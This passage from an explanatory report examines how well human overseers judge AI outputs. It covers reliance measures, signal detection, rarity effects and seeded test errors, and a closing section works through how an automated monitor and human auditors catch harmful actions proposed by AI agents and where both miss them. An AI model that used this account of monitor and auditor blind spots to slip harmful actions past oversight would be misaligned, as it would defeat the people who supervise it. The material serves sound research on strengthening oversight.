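The second study gave people more time and outside sources. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, on similar subjects, over several weeks. For each question, participants gave an initial judgement, read an answer and argument from GPT-4, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. The model was again right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check its answer.

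The lists of suggested questions did not help. Participants with them were right 73% of the time, and those without them 74%. Specialists thought that only about 40% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so better lists might have worked.

Participants in both groups were on average more confident in the model's answer after their research than before, even when that answer was wrong. This also happened in the later part of the study, when they earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias. For instance, a wrong legal argument may state four rules correctly and misapply a fifth. Someone who looks up the first four will find them accurate and may come to trust the conclusion without having checked how the fifth was applied.

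Participants' own research helped somewhat, since they moved less towards the model's answer when it was wrong than when it was right. Some questions may also have misled participants whatever the model answered, because the sources a non-expert finds can support the wrong answer. To separate this effect from confirmation bias, the researchers would have needed to compare how participants' confidence changed on the same questions with and without the model's answer.

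A group of 10 people did the research without seeing the model's answers and were right 73% of the time on average, about the same as the others. Their results varied far more. Two of them, at 90% and 88%, beat all 106 people who had seen the model's answers, and two others scored only 50% and 58%. Those who had seen the answers mostly scored close to the model's own 75%, as you would expect if they usually deferred to it. The group is too small to establish how well people do without the model's answers, and the researchers did not assign people to it at random. But its results suggest that seeing the answers can hold back the best checkers and help the worst.

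In an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), people working with a language model did better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people were less likely to be right when they had more than one exchange with the model. They suspect that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise deferred to the model. This strategy works well while people know things the model does not, but its advantage shrinks as models learn more. It also requires no skill at finding flaws in the model's arguments.

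Hiding the AI's answer until the overseer has finished checking may not remove its influence because, as Recchia and colleagues point out, overseers can often guess the answer. For example, someone judging whether a highly capable model is telling the truth about its own goals knows in advance that it will claim to be trustworthy, and its record on other tasks may make that claim easier to believe. Their studies did not test this situation, and they recommend that future experiments do.

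## Measuring appropriate reliance

Suppose an overseer answers 100 yes-or-no questions, sees an AI's answer to each, and then gives a final answer. The table compares the overseer's first answers with the AI's, using invented counts.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer right at first | 60 | 10 |
| Overseer wrong at first | 20 | 10 |

The overseer alone is right on 70 of 100 questions, and the AI is right on 80. They disagree on 30 questions. The AI is right on 20 of those, and the overseer is right on the other 10.

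### Why agreement rates are not enough

Suppose an overseer answers 100 questions, gets 70 right, and then sees the AI's answers, 30 of which differ. The overseer switches to the AI's answer in 17 of those disagreements and changes nothing else, so the final answers match the AI's 87% of the time. If 16 of the switches correct a mistake and one introduces a mistake, the overseer ends up 85% right. If seven correct a mistake and 10 introduce one, the overseer ends up 67% right, which is worse than the 70% achieved without the AI.

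Two common measures cannot tell these outcomes apart. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives their formulas:

agreement fraction = final answers that match the AI's ÷ all answers

switch fraction = switches to the AI's answer ÷ initial disagreements

Both outcomes have an agreement fraction of 87% and a switch fraction of 57%, because neither formula depends on which answers were right. An approval rate, such as the 97% for Claude Code's permission prompts, is an agreement fraction and has the same flaw.

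Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance. Eight reported the agreement fraction, eight the switch fraction and 16 the accuracy of final decisions. Accuracy does separate the two outcomes above, but it can also improve without the overseer judging the AI's answers any better. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time. If an overseer overrides 30% of its answers at random, the final answers will be right 62% of the time. If the overseer overrides only 10% at random, they will be right 74% of the time, even though the overseer is no better at spotting errors. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, make this argument against judging an intervention by accuracy alone.

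In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the AI was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers caution against taking the overall gain as evidence that explanations help people tell correct advice from incorrect.

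### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of measures that count only the cases in which the person and the AI disagree at first:

relative AI reliance = mistakes the person corrects by switching to the AI's answer ÷ cases where the person was wrong and the AI right

relative self-reliance = right answers the person keeps ÷ cases where the person was right and the AI wrong

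Each measure ranges from 0 to 1. An overseer who corrects 16 of the 20 mistakes and keeps four of the 10 right answers scores 0.8 for relative AI reliance and 0.4 for relative self-reliance. The final accuracy is 60 + 16 + 4 = 80%, the same as the AI alone. Keeping nine right answers instead of four would raise relative self-reliance to 0.9 and accuracy to 85%. By choosing between the two answers, this overseer could reach at most 90%, because both are wrong on 10 questions.

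The pair also determines when the overseer does better than the AI alone:

relative self-reliance × cases only the person gets right > (1 − relative AI reliance) × cases only the AI gets right

In the example, an overseer who corrects 80% of their own mistakes has to keep more than 40% of their right answers to beat the AI. An overseer who corrects only half of their mistakes can't beat the AI even if they keep every right answer.

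Both scores are needed, because someone who ignores the AI completely has a perfect relative self-reliance of 1, and someone who always follows it has a perfect relative AI reliance of 1. Schemmer and colleagues' results illustrate how one score can mislead on its own. They had 199 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's answer. The AI was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers chose reviews on which it was right exactly half the time. Some participants also saw the words that had most influenced the AI's answer.

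| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

Participants without explanations switched to the AI's answer 29.6% of the time when it was right and 28.1% of the time when it was wrong. They were reluctant to switch at all, and whether the advice was right made almost no difference. Keeping 71.9% of their right answers when the advice was wrong is therefore weak evidence that they could recognise wrong advice, although Schemmer and colleagues interpreted it that way.

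With explanations, the two switching rates were 38.9% and 30.5%, so judgement may have improved somewhat. Schemmer and colleagues argue that people did not simply follow the AI more, because relative self-reliance did not fall significantly. But their published test result implies a 95% confidence interval for that change from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about five, so the data don't rule out that people simply followed the AI more.

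The radiography study by Rainey and colleagues recorded judgements before and after AI feedback, which these measures require. If nobody abandoned an answer that the AI had confirmed, the accuracy figures imply a relative AI reliance of about 0.26 and a relative self-reliance of about 0.92. The radiographers and students would then have switched about 26% of the time when the AI was right and 8% of the time when it was wrong. They corrected about as small a share of their mistakes as the people judging hotel reviews, but were much better at choosing when to switch.

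### What the pair leaves out

Schemmer and colleagues exclude cases in which the AI confirms the person's first answer, because nobody can tell whom the person relied on. This makes sense for studying the influence of advice, but it can make an overseer seem better at catching errors than they are. In the example, the AI is wrong 20 times, and the overseer with a relative self-reliance of 0.9 rejects nine of those wrong answers, a catch rate of 45%. Of the 11 errors the overseer accepts, 10 match the overseer's own first answer, and one replaces a right answer.

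The choice of cases also changes the meaning of "over-reliance". Raees and Papangelis describe a traditional view, under which any final acceptance of a wrong answer counts. The overseer who keeps four right answers accepts 16 of the AI's 20 errors, an over-reliance rate of 80%. Under Schemmer and colleagues' view, only abandoned right answers count, so the rate is six out of 10, or 60%. Ten of the 22 studies used the traditional view and 10 used Schemmer and colleagues', so readers can't compare their over-reliance rates without checking which definition each study used. The other two used a "dominance" view, which classifies all eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer by whether the technology helped or harmed the decision.

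Asking people to record an answer before they see the AI's recommendation adds work and changes the task. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that many real decisions involve no independent human judgement before the AI's recommendation, and that people may stick to a first answer once they have given it. Measures that need a first answer therefore suit a second reading of a scan much better than a permission prompt, since a user cannot normally judge a command before the agent proposes it.

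### Signal detection

Signal detection theory describes how people distinguish a signal from noise. It needs only a catch rate and a false rejection rate, so it suits reviewers who see the AI's output before making their own judgment. The standard model assumes that each item arouses some level of suspicion and that the reviewer rejects everything above a cutoff. Harmful items arouse more suspicion on average, but the bell-shaped distributions for harmful and harmless items overlap.

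Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the centres of the two distributions, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between them:

d' = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false rejection rate)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. Spreadsheets have a built-in function for it. A d' of 0 means the reviewer rejects harmful and harmless items at the same rate. The reviewer leans towards approval if c is positive and towards rejection if c is negative.

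Hossain and colleagues published the counts needed to apply these formulas to their four approval screens, but did not calculate d' or c. For the short description, z(45.0%) is −0.13 and z(8.3%) is −1.38. d' is the first value minus the second, or about 1.26, and c is minus half their sum, or about 0.75.

| Screen | Catch rate | False rejection rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 0.75 |
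| Exact arguments | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Chronological log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Consequence screen | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 0.19 |

Reviewers with the consequence screen were better at telling unsafe proposals from benign ones than those with the short description, and they were also less lenient. Both differences raised the catch rate. If they had only been less lenient, the catch rate would have been about 67% and the false rejection rate about 21%. The actual rates were 76% and 14%.

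The change in leniency (c) is more certain than the rise in d'. If the decisions are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.30 to 0.84 for the fall in c, and from just below zero to about 1.06 for the rise in d'. The true intervals are wider because each volunteer made 12 decisions. The longer screens may therefore have made people more suspicious without making them much better judges, although the steady rise in d' across the four screens suggests some real improvement.

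Anthropic did not publish the false rejection rate of the testers who caught 13.6% of its dangerous commands. If that rate was also 13.6%, their d' would be 0. If it was 3%, their d' would be about 0.8, with a very lenient c of about 1.5. More training in recognising danger might help in the first case, while in the second the testers could also catch more dangerous commands by becoming stricter.

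Leniency is not always a fault. Under the model, the cutoff that minimises total harm is

best c = ln[(harmless items ÷ harmful items) × (harm of a false rejection ÷ harm of a miss)] ÷ d'

If a miss and a false rejection are equally bad, a reviewer with a d' of 1.77 who sees one harmful item in 100 does best with a cutoff c of about 2.6. The reviewer should then catch only about 4% of harmful items, because catching more would mean rejecting too many harmless ones. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false rejection, the best c is 0, and the reviewer should catch about 81% of harmful items and reject about 19% of harmless ones. A low catch rate is therefore evidence of poor reliance only if misses are sufficiently worse than false rejections.

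Real suspicion may not follow the bell curves the model assumes. The formulas also fail when a reviewer catches everything or never rejects a harmless item, because z is then infinite. Researchers usually adjust such rates slightly, which can noticeably change the result when a reviewer has seen only a few items. Pooling reviewers with different cutoffs, as in the table, can make the typical reviewer's d' look lower than it is.

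### Following the AI too often, or at the wrong times

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object to defining over-reliance by outcomes. The usual definition counts every wrong AI answer a person accepts as over-reliance, even if the person sensibly always defers to an AI that performs better than they do. When a person with AI help does worse than the AI alone, they may need to rely on it more.

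They define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI. They then compare the person's actual score with three others:

- The baseline is the better score of always following the AI and always following one's own first answer.
- The benchmark is the best expected score from choosing between the two answers case by case, using all the available evidence.
- The constrained benchmark is the best score possible for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the person did, but in the best-chosen cases.

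The person's shortfall from the benchmark then divides into two parts:

reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − actual score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

In the worked example, the baseline is 80. If the evidence always shows who is right, the benchmark is 90, which requires following the AI in 20 of the 30 disagreements. The overseer who corrected 16 of their own mistakes and kept four of their own right answers followed the AI 22 times. At best, someone who followed it that often would have accepted all 20 of its right answers and two wrong ones, for a score of 88.

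| | Keeps 4 of 10 right answers | Keeps 9 of 10 right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Times the AI was followed | 22 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| Constrained benchmark | 88 | 87 |
| Actual score | 80 | 85 |
| Reliance loss | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Discrimination loss | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The first overseer followed the AI only slightly too often, and most of the points they lost came from following it in the wrong cases. A general warning to trust the AI less would do little for this person unless it also helped them choose which answers to doubt. The second overseer had a larger reliance loss because they followed the AI too seldom, but they did much better overall because they were better at choosing when to follow it.

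Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three earlier experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help. They relied on the AI somewhat more than was ideal, but this lowered their performance only a little. Most of their loss in performance came from accepting the AI's answers in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues concluded that explanations should help people recognise where the AI is likely to fail, rather than adjust their overall trust in it.

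In Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that the benchmark was barely higher than the AI's score. Participants had almost no chance to improve on the AI, so their failure to do so is weak evidence about their judgement.

In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be rearrested. Guo and colleagues found that participants who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Judging first, a form of cognitive forcing, seems to have brought the overall amount of reliance closer to the ideal without helping people choose which recommendations to follow. This may partly explain why cognitive forcing has produced such uneven results.

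The benchmark is the framework's weak point. The evidence in each case rarely shows for certain who is right, so a benchmark calculated from the correct answers relies on hindsight. Suppose the evidence only lets an overseer sort the 30 disagreements into two groups of 15, and the AI is right in 13 of the first group and seven of the second. The overseer does best by following the AI in the first group and their own judgment in the second, but this raises the total score only from 80 to 81. An overseer who scores 80 is therefore one point below the best score the evidence allows, rather than the 10 points calculated with hindsight.

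Guo and colleagues deal with this by estimating an upper and a lower bound, using groups of similar cases for the lower one. They acknowledge that discrimination loss doesn't show whether a person misjudged the AI's chances of being right or their own. The framework covers only choices between two answers, so it doesn't apply when someone settles on a figure in between.

### Weight of advice

Numerical estimates, such as the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample, do allow figures in between. For these, researchers often use the weight of advice:

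weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

A pathologist who first estimates 40%, sees the AI's 60% and settles on 55% has a weight of advice of 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75. A score of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it completely. The measure is undefined when the first estimate already matches the AI's.

Like the switch fraction, the weight of advice is calculated without using the correct answer. The pathologist's revision cut the error from 18 points to three if the sample contains 58% tumour cells, but raised it from two points to 13 if the sample contains 42%. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) classifies both measures as descriptions of how people rely on AI, and treats whether they should rely on it as a harder problem. One remedy is to report the average weight separately for helpful and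 harmful advice.

### Calibration of confidence and trust

An overseer who knows when they are unsure can ask for a second check. The Brier score measures how well stated confidence matches results:

Brier score = average of (stated probability of being right − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the decision was right and 0 if it was wrong

A person who is 80% confident scores 0.04 when right and 0.64 when wrong, and lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

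Hossain and colleagues reported Brier scores that improved from 0.210 with the short description to 0.143 with the consequence screen. Most of that improvement came from better decisions. A person who always states their overall accuracy, a, as their confidence scores a × (1 − a). This constant rating would have scored 0.216 with the short description, where accuracy was 68.3%, and 0.155 with the consequence screen, where accuracy was 80.8%. The volunteers' actual ratings scored only about 0.006 and 0.012 better. With either screen, their confidence would therefore have been of little use for choosing which decisions to recheck.

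Researchers can also measure how well calibrated people's trust in an AI is by subtracting the AI's actual accuracy from the accuracy people estimate. By this measure, the students in Skitka's flight simulator trusted their aid too little, underestimating its accuracy by about 12 percentage points, yet they still followed most of its false directives.

Questionnaires about trust are a poor substitute for observing what people do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' self-reported reliance correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed the AI's advice, accounting for about 18% of the variation between people. In Rainey and colleagues' study, reported trust fell over the course of the study even though AI feedback improved participants' overall accuracy. The fall was arguably reasonable, since the AI was often wrong, but the trust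 ratings alone would not have shown that the feedback helped.

### Whether the person and AI beat either alone

Human–AI complementarity usually means that the two together do better than the better of them alone. Schemmer and colleagues go further and count reliance as appropriate only if it achieves this:

accuracy of person with AI > the higher of the person's accuracy and the AI's accuracy

Their participants failed this test. Those who saw explanations were 56.3% accurate, compared with 50% for the AI on the selected reviews, but this was not significantly better than people's accuracy without advice.

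Schoeffer and colleagues compare the result only with the AI alone, which is the relevant comparison when the alternative is to remove the overseer. For yes-or-no decisions, their definitions imply a simple rule:

change in accuracy from adding the person = share of decisions correctly overridden − share wrongly overridden

This calculation doesn't require the overseer to answer first. In the worked example, the overseer who kept four right answers made four correct overrides and four wrong ones, for a net change of zero, while the one who kept nine gained five points.

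Complementarity becomes harder to achieve as the AI improves. Suppose a person is still right 70% of the time, but the AI is now right on 97 of the 100 questions and wrong on only one that the person gets right. The person can then improve on the AI's score by at most one question, and wrongly overriding the AI on any of the 28 questions that only it gets right would cancel that gain. The person could be as skilled as before and no longer achieve complementarity.

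The test also treats all mistakes as equally harmful. The overseer with four correct and four wrong overrides adds nothing to accuracy, but may still be worth employing if accepting a wrong output does much more harm than rejecting a correct one. For oversight of dangerous actions, comparing total harm is therefore more useful than comparing accuracy.

### Choosing a measure

Researchers have tried most of these measures in a narrow range of conditions. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies used novices and that seven used simulated AI. Most of the studies measured isolated decisions, so they can't show whether an overseer's reliance changes over weeks of use. The review also found much more attention to over-reliance than to under-reliance. Raees and Papangelis call for standard definitions and for new measures suited to generative AI, because its outputs often have no single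 right answer and people can edit them instead of just accepting or rejecting them.

When a task has no right answer, as in the experiment with causal inference specialists, researchers can measure the AI's influence but not how much of that influence was appropriate. When an answer exists but nobody knows it at the time, an organisation has to establish it later or plant known errors.

For a person who approves or rejects an agent's actions, the most practical starting point is to measure the catch rate, the false rejection rate, and the harm of each kind of mistake. A study of whether advice misleads experts also needs the answers they gave before seeing the advice. The table lists the data each measure requires and the main thing it doesn't capture.

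| Measure | Data needed | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement or approval rate | Final decisions and AI outputs | Whether the outputs were right |
| Switch fraction | First and final answers, AI answers | Whether the switches were improvements |
| Weight of advice | First, final and AI estimates | Whether the advice was worth following |
| Final accuracy | Final and right answers | Whether a gain came from better judgement or more deference |
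| Relative AI reliance and self-reliance | First, final, AI and right answers | Errors that the person and AI share |
| d' and c | Decisions on known harmful and harmless items | Whether the cutoff suits the real prevalence and harms |
| Reliance and discrimination loss | First, final, AI and right answers, case evidence, value of each outcome | Why the person chose the wrong cases; depends on an uncertain benchmark |
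| Brier score | Stated confidence and right answers | Whether a better score came from better decisions or better self-knowledge |
| Trust ratings and estimates of AI accuracy | Questionnaire answers; actual AI accuracy for calibration | What people do when a particular output is wrong |
| Complementarity | Accuracy of the person, the AI and both together | Unequal harms, and how the result came about |

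## What human audit can contribute to AI oversight

An overseer's catch rate covers only the outputs they see. The harm an oversight scheme prevents also depends on which outputs reach the overseer, how many do, and what happens to the rest.

In a common arrangement, an automated monitor checks every action an AI agent proposes and flags the suspicious ones for a person to approve or reject. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three human roles. Someone in the loop approves each decision, someone on the loop watches the system and steps in on exceptions, and someone over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance. A person who decides only on flagged actions is on the loop, and the monitor picks out the exceptions. AI control researchers, who design safeguards meant to hold even if a model is untrustworthy, often rely on that person to decide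 correctly.

### How many harmful actions auditors stop

Suppose AI agents propose 1,000,000 actions, 100 of them harmful. The monitor flags 90 of the harmful actions and 1% of the other 999,900. Auditors then see 10,089 actions, and about 1 in 112 of those is harmful. These counts are invented, but two of the catch rates in the table come from experiments. Volunteers using Hossain and colleagues' consequence screen caught 75.8% of unsafe proposals, and the testers in Anthropic's coding study caught 13.6% of dangerous commands.

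| Auditors' catch rate | Harmful actions stopped | Flagged but approved | Never flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90 | 0 | 10 |
| 75.8% | 68 | 22 | 10 |
| 13.6% | 12 | 78 | 10 |

Auditors never see the 10 harmful actions that the monitor doesn't flag, so even perfect auditors can't stop more than 90. In general,

share of harmful actions stopped = share the monitor flags × auditors' catch rate on flagged actions

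Because the two shares multiply, a better monitor achieves little if auditors miss most of the harmful actions it flags. If the monitor flagged 95 harmful actions instead of 90, auditors who catch 75.8% of them would stop about four more, while auditors who catch 13.6% would stop less than one more.

Reviewing 10,089 actions also takes about 93 hours at 33 seconds per action, the median with the consequence screen. If the agents take a million actions in a day, the organisation needs about 12 people working eight hours each without a break.

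Auditors will also reject some harmless actions. The volunteers with the consequence screen rejected 14.2% of benign proposals, which would be about 1,420 actions in this example. Only about one in 22 rejected actions would be harmful, and someone would have to sort out the delays caused by the others.

The auditors' contribution depends on what would happen without them. If flagged actions would otherwise go ahead, auditors with the consequence screen prevent 68 harmful actions. But the organisation could instead block everything the monitor flags, which would stop all 90 harmful actions and 9,999 harmless ones. Compared with automatic blocking, the auditors let through about 8,580 harmless actions and 22 harmful ones, which makes the agents more useful but slightly less safe. Even ignoring the 93 hours of work, this is worthwhile only if a harmful action does less than about 390 times the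 damage of blocking a harmless one. Deleting a customer database could easily do more damage than that, while sending a badly worded internal email would not.

Checking a random sample of unflagged actions is a poor way to find what the monitor missed when harm is this rare. Only 10 of the 989,911 unflagged actions are harmful, so a sample of 10,000 would contain 0.1 harmful actions on average, and reviewing it would take another 92 hours. Even if the monitor stopped working, such a sample would contain only one harmful action on average. Testing the monitor properly requires feeding it actions known to be harmful.

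### Why auditors miss more when harm is rare

Half of the proposals shown to Hossain and colleagues' volunteers were unsafe, compared with one in 112 for the auditors in the example. When targets are rare, people can miss a much larger share of them, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searched noisy displays for tools among other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

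People searching for something rare tend to look at fewer objects and decide sooner that nothing is there, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. They also become less willing to call an ambiguous object a target, so they make fewer correct detections and fewer false alarms. In signal detection theory, this is a rise in the criterion, c. Studies disagree about whether sensitivity, d', also falls. The rise in c is sensible when targets are rare, unless a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

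Some misses are slips. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, explain that people who repeatedly answer "absent" can get into the habit of responding too fast. Letting them correct their last answer removes the effect in easy searches but not in difficult ones, which suggests that a confirmation button would not solve the problem for auditors either.

Professionals show the effect too. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) describes an experiment in which a hospital added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Cancer remained rare, at about 1% of cases, and none of the radiologists reported recognising a planted case. They missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 planted cases in one sitting, where half had cancer, and missed 12%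 of the cancers. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those seven can't have been especially hard to see.

The two settings also differed in that the radiologists knew the second one was a study. That could have made them more careful, but they could also have taken more care in the clinic, where they believed the patients were real. The researchers considered it impractical to avoid this problem. Radiologists would notice at once if half of their patients had cancer, and a laboratory test with a 1% cancer rate would require thousands of healthy mammograms.

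*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) found a similar shift in a larger sample. The study used mammograms of 379 women with cancer and 379 healthy women from a Swedish screening programme. The original radiologists, working at normal prevalence, had recalled 61% of the women with cancer and 2% of the healthy women. Other radiologists, who read the same images without knowing that half of the women had cancer, recalled 81% and 33%. The criterion c, calculated from these rates, fell from about 0.9 to about −0.2. The researchers suspect that the study readers gradually realised how common cancer was and became more willing to recall women. These readers also lacked the earlier images and medical histories that the original radiologists had, which may explain some of the false recalls.

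Six weeks later, the same readers assessed the images again with an AI program calibrated for ordinary screening. They recalled 75% of the women with cancer and 14% of the healthy women. The program alone would have flagged 69% and 4%, so both of the readers' rates moved towards the program's. With AI, they missed 39 cancers that they had found without it and found 16 that they had missed without it. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish this general shift from following individual wrong suggestions. The shift might be useful if a screening service chooses the program's threshold well, since readers would then become more consistent. However, the readers always worked without AI first, so the order may have contributed to the change. If auditors respond to a monitor's risk scores in the same way, the monitor's threshold will affect how they judge actions as well as which actions they see.

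How often each kind of target appears also matters. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed a very large set of data from a baggage-screening game. Of the 78 illegal items in the game, 30 appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found these 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. If the 90 flagged harmful actions in the worked example were of 30 kinds, each kind would make up about 0.03% of what the auditors see.

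Tests with many errors therefore probably overstate the share of errors that auditors catch in ordinary work. In the hospital study, detection was 18 percentage points lower when cancer was rare. If the catch rate of auditors with the consequence screen fell by the same amount, it would be about 58%, and they would stop 52 harmful actions instead of 68. They would probably also reject fewer harmless actions.

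This is an illustration rather than a forecast, because the evidence comes from people looking for objects in images. The effect could be larger or smaller when people judge whether an agent has permission to send a file, which takes reading and reasoning. Rarity may explain some of the testers' poor result in Anthropic's study, where each session contained a single dangerous command. The monitor reduces the problem considerably by raising the share of harmful actions among those people review from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 112.

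### Seeded errors and airport security

In ordinary work, nobody knows how many approved actions were harmful, so an organisation can't calculate its auditors' catch rate. It can estimate that rate by seeding the work with known errors. Airports already do this with threat image projection, in which an X-ray machine adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who reports the threat learns immediately that it was a test.

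*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that threat image projection makes threats more common, gives screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get, and records how many threats they find. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum detection rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. At the European airport in the study, screeners found 88% of the projected threats.

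That figure may overstate how well screeners find real weapons, because a screener can score well by recognising fakes. The researchers asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the airport's projected images. After correction for the deliberate oversampling of missed threats, 34% of the images had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse where no attacker would hide it. These problems were more common when the system projected a threat onto loose items in a tray (65%) than onto a bag (8%).

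Seeded errors might also improve detection. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for the prevalence effect in the laboratory, including slower responses and a second searcher. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) spread seeded targets through the whole task instead. In four experiments, students searched for letters among similar shapes, where real targets were rare. In one experiment with 81 students, adding 50 displays with seeded targets raised detection of the real targets from 68.7% to 74.4%. The benefit did not depend on telling people whether they had found the seeded targets, which suggests that it came mainly from making targets seem more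 common. Feedback did seem to help with targets that the researchers seeded less often.

The gain did not extend to targets that the researchers never seeded. When students searched for Ts and Os but only Ts were seeded, they got better at finding Ts but not Os. Eye tracking in another experiment showed that this was because people looked first at shapes resembling the most frequently seeded target. For AI oversight, this implies that seeding only obvious data leaks could make auditors better at catching data leaks but not unauthorised payments. The benefit might extend further with categories such as "weapon" than with single letters, but Becker and colleagues did not test this.

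Chen and Howe's results were less encouraging. They compared two methods that took the same amount of work. In one, two people searched every image. In the other, one person searched each image, and the time saved was used for extra images that always contained a target, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. The extra targets made people more willing to report a target, which increased both hits and false alarms, but there was no convincing evidence that they made people better at telling targets from other shapes. The researchers advised against a clinical trial. Their comparison included only seven pairs of initial searchers in each experiment, so it could have missed a moderate improvement.

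Evidence from actual airports is more favourable. Becker and colleagues cite research in which threat detection rose at airports that adopted image projection, compared with airports that did not. Screeners in that research also found the work more engaging. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, is more cautious and suggests that projected threats may not yet look real enough to make threats seem more common to screeners.

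An organisation that audits AI actions could start with fairly few seeded errors. In the worked example, 100 seeded errors would add about 55 minutes of review and let the organisation estimate a catch rate near 75% to within about eight percentage points. But if 12 auditors shared the work, each would see only about eight seeded errors, too few to judge anyone individually. The organisation would need about 1,020 seeded errors and more than nine hours of extra review to make one flagged action in 10 harmful, the prevalence in Becker and colleagues' first experiment before they added any seeds.

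The false rejection rate is easier to measure. More than 99% of the flagged actions in the example are harmless, so the share of ordinary actions that auditors reject is a good approximation.

Seeded actions must look real to the auditor and must never run. Anthropic kept them from running by changing only the text that testers saw. Making them look real is harder, because an auditor may notice that a planted command doesn't fit the rest of the session. An organisation can seed only the kinds of harm it has thought of, so a high score is weak evidence that auditors would catch other kinds. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) calls such planted errors "canaries" and proposes using missed ones to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. It also warns that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to do well on the measure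 instead of the job.

### Automating, redesigning or reserving human review

Proposals for improving oversight differ on how much of it people should do. One is to automate routine approvals, as Anthropic did with auto mode in Claude Code. A classifier doesn't get tired, and the one Anthropic used blocked far more dangerous commands than the human testers did. Adding the testers' reviews to the classifier would have made almost no difference.

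The case for automation is strongest when the danger is visible in the action itself and blocking a harmless action does little harm, and it is weaker when the decision depends on what the user meant. Automation also gives any remaining reviewers fewer chances to notice that the classifier has deteriorated.

Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to redesign both the tools and the job. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because extended use of AI weakens the attention, judgement and expertise that checking requires. They add that the problem could reinforce itself if developers treat approvals as a sign of success when they train a system, because hurried approvals would then favour output that is easy to approve over output that is right.

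They suggest tools that ask people to record their own view first, group related actions for review, and automatically check anything that doesn't need judgement. Their suggestions for employers include breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and performance targets that don't reward speed alone. They would also separate roles so that the person who approves an output doesn't benefit from its approval.

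One objection they discuss is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that judging a search result is much easier than following an agent as it carries out a plan with many steps, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to keep up. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will be enough. They partly agree but point out that no interface can remove the fatigue of a long session or give users expertise they lack.

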